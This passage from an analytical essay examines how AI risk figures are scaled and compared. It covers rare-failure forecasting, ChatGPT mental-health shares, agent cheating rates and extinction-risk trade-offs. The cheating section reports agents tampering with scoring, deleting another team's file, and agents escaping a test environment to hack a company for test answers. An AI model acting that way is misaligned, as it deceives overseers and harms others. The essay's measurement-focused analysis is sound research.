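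Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy. If its error rate were constant and it never corrected an error, that would be about one error in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues also point out that the formula can support optimism about long tasks, because cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% makes the achievable task ten times as long.

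Outside checks can remove most of the remaining errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small model to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error per 1,000 moves, the chance of a perfect run would be about 10<sup>−456</sup>. They gave each move to a separate copy of the model and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and the lead required is *k* votes, the chance of choosing the right move is at least

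1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

With *p* at 99.9% and *k* at 3, the error rate is about one per billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. The actual run had no errors. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four votes for the same chance.

The puzzle suited voting because the instructions included the full strategy and two answers could be compared exactly. Voting also requires the copies to make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

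METR's finding that recent models complete tasks about a work week long half the time also counts against LeCun's assumptions. Suppose such a task takes a million tokens. If errors were permanent, a 50% success rate would require an error rate below one per million tokens. Either errors that ruin the work are extremely rare, or models fix most of them. LeCun's argument therefore doesn't prove that long correct answers are impossible. The finding doesn't rule out the weaker claim that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, which is also true in Ord's constant-hazard model of task length.

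### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The same formula fits better when *n* counts queries and a single failure does lasting harm. If a model tells someone how to make a chemical weapon, it can't undo this by correcting itself in the next answer.

Developers test models on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, far too few to find a one-in-a-million failure. With no failures in 900 tests, the true rate could be as high as 0.33% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a billion similar queries a day would produce 3.3 million failures.

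Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by estimating its "elicitation probability", the chance that a model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces a refusal every time a tester tries it may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing something dangerous. The method then has three steps:

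1. Measure the elicitation probability of every test query and take the ten highest.
2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the worst of 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>. Multiplying the number of queries by ten has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10<sup>−2</sup>, and the worst of 100,000 will have 10<sup>−1</sup>. Trying each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly show no failures, yet the forecast is that a deployment 100 times larger will include a query that fails a tenth of the time.

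Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is far better than no forecast, but it is still a hundredfold range, from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. They also forecast how likely models were to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their average error for the worst case was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler statistical method.

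The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but didn't check this because of the cost. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. The line is fitted to only ten points, so an unusual test set can shift the whole forecast.

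Exposure here means the number of similar queries, not all queries. If a model gets a billion queries a day and one in a million is a request for a dangerous recipe, it gets 1,000 such requests a day, and 90,000 in three months. Applying the forecast to all billion queries would greatly overstate the risk.

### Weekly shares of ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that, in a given week, about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes that OpenAI's chief executive had put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the two user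 percentages by that number to get about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. The multiplication is valid because the percentages and the user count are both weekly.

Multiplying by 52 to get a yearly number of people isn't valid, because someone who shows signs in ten different weeks would count ten times. If the same people use ChatGPT every week, the correct conversion is

yearly share = weekly share × 52 / average number of weeks with signs per affected person

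| Average weeks with signs per affected person | Psychosis or mania, yearly share | Suicidal planning or intent, yearly share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 0.36% | 0.78% |
| 52 | 0.07% | 0.15% |

OpenAI didn't publish the number of weeks in which affected users showed signs, so its figures are compatible with anything in this 52-fold range. This also rules out a direct comparison with a yearly prevalence, which counts everyone who had symptoms at any time in twelve months. Suppose a survey found that 4% of people plan or intend suicide at some point in a year. That would match OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% if affected users showed signs in about two weeks of the year.

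The City AM article *ChatGPT* made a related mistake when it reported that 0.15% of users show "routine suicidal thoughts". OpenAI's figure includes any user who had at least one conversation with signs of such thoughts in the week, so it doesn't show that the thoughts are routine.

A valid comparison would use the share of people who show the same signs in a single week, in a population of similar age and nationality. Or OpenAI could count each user who showed signs over a year once, and divide by everyone who used ChatGPT that year. The definitions would also have to match, since a sign in a conversation isn't a diagnosis. Even then, the comparison would show only whether users differ from other people. To find out whether ChatGPT causes harm, researchers would need to follow similar people who do and don't use it.

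False alarms are another problem with such small shares. OpenAI explains that when a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.07% of users would flag 560,000 people a week even if none of them had symptoms.

OpenAI's safety tests can't supply the missing failure rate. Its new model gave acceptable answers in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were difficult, and warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use. We therefore can't apply the other 9% to 1.2 million people and conclude that the model fails 108,000 of them a week. OpenAI also reports that unsatisfactory answers in real use fell by 65%, but doesn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and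 the first would leave ten times as many bad answers.

### Cheating per run and harm per year

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. Its rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Both models faced the same scenarios, so the rates support the claim that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks like these.

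An average of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the rate for a company whose work resembles that one scenario would be 25 times the average. Gray Swan chose the scenarios to test for cheating, not to match the mix of work people give to agents.

To get from this rate to harm per year, one needs several more numbers:

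harm per year = runs per year × cheating rate in those runs × average harm per case of cheating

A model with a lower cheating rate can still cheat more times a year if it is run more often. If the test rates applied to everyday work, a model that cheats in 0.8% of 100 million runs a year would cheat 800,000 times, while one that cheats in 62.8% of 1 million runs a year would cheat 628,000 times.

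The harm per case varies even more. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes a much more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. Each would count as one run with cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that more capable models could do more harm even if their cheating rate stays constant, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

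The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the results to higher-stakes settings. Anthropic research cited by InternetUA gives this some support, because models that learned to cheat in training went on to behave worse. That is a reason to worry about a model with a high cheating rate, but it doesn't show that the model would cheat in 62.8% of high-stakes runs, or in any other particular share.

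Cheating rates from different studies often have different denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1% of passes on a set of cybersecurity tasks involved cheating, and contrasted this with an earlier finding of cheating in 0.3% of logs. But models passed only 41.5% of the time, so passes with cheating were 15.4% of all attempts. If the earlier logs included failed attempts, the rates differ by a factor of about 50, not 120. That is still a large gap, though the studies also differed in their models and methods. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

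Incident databases, by contrast, record harm but not exposure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, of which 3.4% describe severe harm and 40.7% negligible harm. Nobody knows how many runs produced those reports or how many incidents went unreported. Multiplying the 3.4% by Gray Swan's cheating rates would not give a rate of severe harm, because only 6% of the reports involve reward hacking and people are more likely to report incidents that harmed them. Estimating harm per year would require a random sample of real runs, with the same people checking each run for both cheating and damage, and a count of how many such runs take place in a year.

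## Weighing a one-time risk against yearly risks and benefits

Readers can compare yearly harms with each other, but a P(doom) is usually a single total, which causes confusion in arguments about delaying advanced AI. Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. Someone who hopes that superintelligent AI would cure disease and ageing might say that a year's delay means 62 million deaths. Someone who fears a 10% chance of extinction might answer that 10% is far more than 0.75%, even though the 10% is a one-time risk and the 0.75% recurs every year.

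But the 10% is a one-time risk and the 0.75% is a yearly rate. At that rate, ordinary deaths would take about 14 years to kill a tenth of the people alive today. Delaying AI also saves nobody from it unless the risk falls during the delay. The 0.75% should therefore be compared with how much a year of delay lowers the risk.

### The break-even for a year of delay

Let *m* be the share of people who die in an ordinary year, *p*<sub>0</sub> the risk of extinction if developers launch superintelligence now, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the risk if they launch it a year later. On average, launching now leaves a share 1 − *p*<sub>0</sub> of today's people alive, and waiting leaves (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>). Waiting leaves more people alive if

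*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *m*(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)

When the risk is small, a year's delay must lower it by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. When the remaining risk is 50%, the delay needs to lower it by only 0.38 points, because half of the people who die during the delay would have died in the launch anyway. A year's delay that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% saves more lives than are lost during it, but a drop to only 9.5% is too small.

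P(doom) alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether to wait. By this calculation, someone who puts the risk at 2% should favour a year's delay that halves it, while someone who puts it at 50% should oppose a delay that doesn't reduce it.

The calculation assumes that only people alive today count, that every death weighs the same, and that superintelligence would end ordinary deaths immediately. The speed matters less than the share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent. If cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would still push them back by a year. But if AI would eventually prevent only half of ordinary deaths, the break-even value would halve.

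Weighing deaths equally makes sense if every survivor gains centuries of life, but age matters if AI adds little to the normal lifespan. Suppose the people who die in an ordinary year would otherwise have lived another 10 years, while the average person has 40 years left. Counting years of life instead of deaths then lowers the break-even to about 0.19 points.

### Bostrom's papers of 2003 and 2026

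Counting future people changes the break-even point the most. Bostrom later summarized "Astronomical Waste" (2003) as arguing that even very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they lower existential risk. The risk in that argument is a one-time total, and each year of delay loses one year of a very long future. If that future would last a billion years, all equally valuable, a year's delay loses a billionth of its value. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would then make up for a delay of ten million years.

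*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-time risk from AI against the risk of extinction from other causes, which accumulates during a delay. The break-even formula is the same, with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes in place of the death rate. If that chance is 0.1% a year, a delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points per year of delay.

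Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Without superintelligence, these people have 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. Launching immediately therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%. Both sides cover whole lifetimes, so the units are sound.

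But the 97% limit is based on average remaining years of life. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would also raise that average, from 40 years to 42. Few people would accept such a launch, and Bostrom goes on to consider models in which extra years bring less and less benefit.

The more useful part of the paper asks how long to wait. If the risk starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and the yearly death rate is *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after it, the best delay is

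*t* = (1/*r*) ln(*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>))

or zero if this is negative. Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40, or 2.5% a year, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives an average of 40 more years. But this is more than three times the actual death rate of 0.75%. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. The model has them dying at the same rate from the start, so it greatly overstates the deaths during a short delay. The table applies Bostrom's formula with both rates.

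| Risk at the start | Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay at 2.5% deaths a year | Best delay at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest delays in the last column are somewhat too long, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages. But even at 1% a year, the best delay in the second row would be more than eight years instead of eight months. Using 0.75% for everything would also be wrong, since it implies that people would live another 133 years without AI. The 2.5% rate suits a choice between launching now and never launching, while 0.75% suits a choice between launching now and launching a few years from now.

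Bostrom's later models keep the 2.5% and add a preference for benefits that come sooner, a better quality of life after the launch, and safety research that goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

The break-even supports a pause at that stage. If the risk falls from 20% to 10% in the first year, that drop of 10 percentage points is many times the break-even. If the risk is later 5% and falling by a tenth each year, another year of pause lowers it by only half a point, so the pause should end. The advice to keep the pause brief is weaker, because it relies partly on a death rate that is too high.

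Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, objects that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues for AI accelerationism, which Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom did leave out much that matters to such critics. In the preface to the forum version, Bostrom explains that he left the analysis for humanity as a whole to future work, and that other factors would affect which timing is best overall. The result therefore applies to the life expectancy of people alive today, and anyone who also cares about future generations should be willing to wait longer for the same fall in risk.

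### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs extinction against economic growth, using a yearly risk in one model and a one-time risk in another. In the first, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% or 2% chance of extinction. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up". The model implies that society should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States that value is now about 6.

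With a 1% yearly risk, the ratio is 10. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. That takes 40 years, over which the total extinction risk is 33%. With a 2% yearly risk, the ratio is 5, already below 6, so society should stop at once. A reader who took the 1% for a one-time risk would think Jones was accepting a total risk of 1% instead of 33%.

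In the other model, the whole risk comes at the moment people adopt AI. Jones assumes that wellbeing levels off as people get richer. In one version, society should accept an existential risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, but up to 29% if AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, while extra consumption brings less and less benefit.

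The death rate and the extinction risk both concern lives, but the death rate is yearly and the extinction risk is one-time. The discount rate, which sets how much less a later year counts, converts one into the other. In this model, the value of the future is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the discount rate and the death rate. Jones sets the discount rate, after subtracting the birth rate, at 1%. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% then lowers the sum from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more, and a one-time risk of 25% cancels that gain. With a discount rate of −0.45%, the same cut lowers the sum from 0.55% to 0.05%, and only a 91% risk cancels the gain. Longer lives can therefore justify a large one-time risk in this model, but how large depends mostly on the discount rate.

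### A mixed unit in a spending estimate

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares a one-time risk with yearly spending, and a rough calculation near the start gets the units right. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. This assumes that the spending removes the whole risk.

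The full model in the March 2025 version gives a far higher figure, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, although spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. This can't be right given the model's own values. The model treats income and consumption as equal, so the spending would cost each person 15.8% of average US consumption ($56,000 a year), or about $88,000 over ten years. It would lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the time the risk arrives, so the benefit is only about $25,000 per person.

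The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but measures the value of life in single years of income, which makes the benefit ten times too large. With both in the same unit, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero, and 15.8% is the right answer for a one-time risk of 10%. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%, and at 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year.

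If only people alive today count, Jones's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified therefore fails at the paper's central estimate of the risk. The claim holds for anyone who puts the one-time risk at 2.6% or more and accepts Jones's other assumptions.

| Work | Risk from AI | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | One-time | Years of delay to a very long future |
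| Bostrom, 2026 | One-time, falling as safety improves | Yearly deaths of people alive today |
| Jones, 2023, first model | Yearly, 1% or 2% | Growth of 10% a year |
| Jones, 2023, second model | One-time, on adopting AI | Lasting changes in growth and yearly deaths |
| Jones, 2025 | One-time, 1% after about ten years | Yearly spending |

### Risk per century and risk over a billion years

Some existential risks recur because each century brings a new chance of nuclear war or a pandemic. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that writers often state the total risk over a very long time when they should state the risk per period. A constant risk of *r* per century gives a cumulative risk of 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup> over *N* centuries.

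Thorstad applies this to Bostrom's 2013 scenario, in which a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years. With lifespans of a hundred years, that makes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by "one-millionth of one percentage point", or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would be worth at least 10<sup>8</sup> lives. The multiplication is correct if 10<sup>−8</sup> is the cut in cumulative risk over the billion years.

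A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk is constant, a chance of just one in 10<sup>8</sup> of lasting that long requires

(1 − *r*)<sup>10,000,000</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>, so *r* = 18.4 / 10,000,000 = 1.84 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

The 2023 working paper gives 1.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, which would make the chance of survival 11 times too high. The error doesn't affect Thorstad's argument, because either number is about 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% per century that many people who worry about these risks estimate. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's "small" reduction is actually very large.

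This conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. People alive today could also raise the chance of a billion-year future by making only this century safer. How much that would be worth depends on how dangerous later centuries will be.

### Why the level of risk cancels out

An earlier paper, by Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works this out with a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is

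*W* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through the century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth *v* for the century itself plus *W* for the future after it, which together make *v*/*r*. The gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk level cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century. Halving the 20% risk removes ten times as many percentage points, but the future it protects is a tenth as long, averaging 5 centuries instead of 50.

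The fraction *f* has no unit, but the gain depends on how long the cut in risk lasts. Halving the risk for only a decade gains about five years.

If people instead cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the cut is worth less when the risk is high. A one-point cut is worth half a century when the risk is 2% per century, but a twentieth of a century when it is 20%. In a later paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses this to argue that pessimism about existential risk undermines the claim that reducing it has astronomical value.

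The value of reducing one danger also falls when other dangers remain. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut biological risks by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years, and in the most favourable of their three models the programme cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad recalculated this estimate with a total risk of 20% per century, which raised the cost to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk for only one century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. For comparison, Thorstad puts the cost of the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

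### If the danger is temporary

A lasting fall in risk changes these results completely. According to the time-of-perils hypothesis, which people often attribute to the astronomer Carl Sagan, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but humanity will be much safer if it gets through. Suppose the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries and *r*<sub>safe</sub> in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

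*fv*(1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>) + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*V*<sub>safe</sub>

where *V*<sub>safe</sub>, the value of the future once the danger has passed, is *v*(1 − *r*<sub>safe</sub>)/*r*<sub>safe</sub>. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%. With a constant risk, the answer would be 0.1.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% | Later risk of one in a million |
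|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2.0 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 5 centuries | 0.88 | 82 | 8,200 |
| 10 centuries | 0.36 | 27 | 2,700 |
| 50 centuries | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Reducing the present risk has very large value only if the danger ends fairly soon and the later risk is very low. When the danger is temporary, a higher estimate of the present risk can strengthen the case for action. If the danger lasts one century and the later risk is very low, doubling the present risk doubles the value of cutting it by a tenth. If the danger lasts five centuries, the value is highest when the risk is about 20% per century. Above that, the value falls because humanity is too likely to die out in one of the later dangerous centuries.

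Thorstad argues that the time-of-perils hypothesis is probably false. Lowering the risk permanently would require every later generation to keep it low, and no generation can force the next one to do so.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, explains why AI may be an exception. The reply distinguishes a "state risk", such as nuclear war, which lasts as long as the weapons exist, from a "transition risk", such as the arrival of superintelligence, which people may face only once. A safe superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers.

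The reply also objects to using a constant rate when nobody knows the true rate. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the true figure was at least ten times lower. Suppose a reader finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely. The right calculation averages the chances of survival under each rate, which gives an 18% chance of surviving 10,000 years, almost all of it from the lower rate. Using the average rate of 0.055% gives only 0.4%, which makes a long future seem much less likely than it is.

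### Mistakes or disputed assumptions

Ord replied to Thorstad in comments on the forum version of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Ord accepted that lasting a billion years requires an average risk of about one in a billion a year, and pointed out that the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years. Ord argued that Bostrom's calculation needs only a small chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that humanity's risk will fall that low, and that the action Bostrom was evaluating doesn't have to cause the fall.

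The point about causes is right, and it answers Thorstad's charge that Bostrom was describing an enormous change. But one in a million is too small to support Bostrom's number. The table shows the expected lives saved by cutting this century's risk by 10<sup>−8</sup> in Bostrom's scenario. The later risk either falls to one in a billion a year or stays at 20% per century.

| Chance that risk falls to one in a billion a year after this century | Expected lives saved |
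|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| One in a million | About 110 |
| 10% | 6.3 million |
| Certain | 63 million |

Bostrom's figure of 100 million holds only if there is no later risk. Ord's best guess for the chance of such a fall in risk is much higher than one in a million, and a 10% chance gives a result within a factor of 16 of Bostrom's. Bostrom's figure therefore depends on the chance of lasting safety.

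Ord also objected to the word "mistakes", because Thorstad uses the same expected-value calculation as the people he criticises and disagrees with them about how risk and population will change. The objection is fair. A constant risk is as much an assumption as a falling one, and Thorstad gives reasons for assuming it but doesn't prove it. Confusing risk per century with cumulative risk would be a real mistake, but Bostrom didn't make it if his sentence refers to cumulative risk. Thorstad calls the claim misleading, not strictly false.

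The population assumption can be disputed in the same way. Thorstad cites demographers who project at most 30 billion future births if fertility stays low. With that many future lives, Bostrom's 10<sup>−8</sup> reduction in risk would save at most 300 people. Ord thinks that including the possibility of a permanent decline would hardly change the expected value, because the average depends mostly on the cases in which the population stays large.

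Bentham's Bulldog (2025) extends the point about averages in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy humanity first. Together these lower the value of preventing a catastrophe a hundredfold, which makes no practical difference if the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

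In the table for a temporary danger, a hundredfold reduction lowers the value from 200 centuries to 2, which is still 20 times the result with a constant risk. The reply therefore refutes the claim that Thorstad's corrections must make the value small. But its conclusion depends on a small chance of an enormous future. Ord suggests that this dependence would be a better target for criticism, because it is reasonable to doubt that expected value is the right guide when most of it comes from very unlikely outcomes.

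### The value of reducing AI risk without a long future

Even in Thorstad's simple model, reducing the risk from AI has great value. Suppose AI is the only danger and people cut this century's risk from 10% to 9%. That one-tenth cut is worth a tenth of a century, or ten years, of all human life. Ord says a high continuing risk lowers the benefits from "overwhelming" to just "large". Only the claim of astronomical value needs a reasonable chance of lasting safety.

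In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make the related argument that standard cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no special weight to the distant future.

Lowering a one-time risk of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 1% of the about 8.3 billion people alive today, or 83 million lives. Thorstad quotes an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 83 million lives would cost about $415 billion, so AI safety work would save present lives more cheaply if it lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point for less than about $4 billion. This comparison depends on how much a given amount of money lowers the risk, which Jones had to assume, but it doesn't require any assumption about later centuries.
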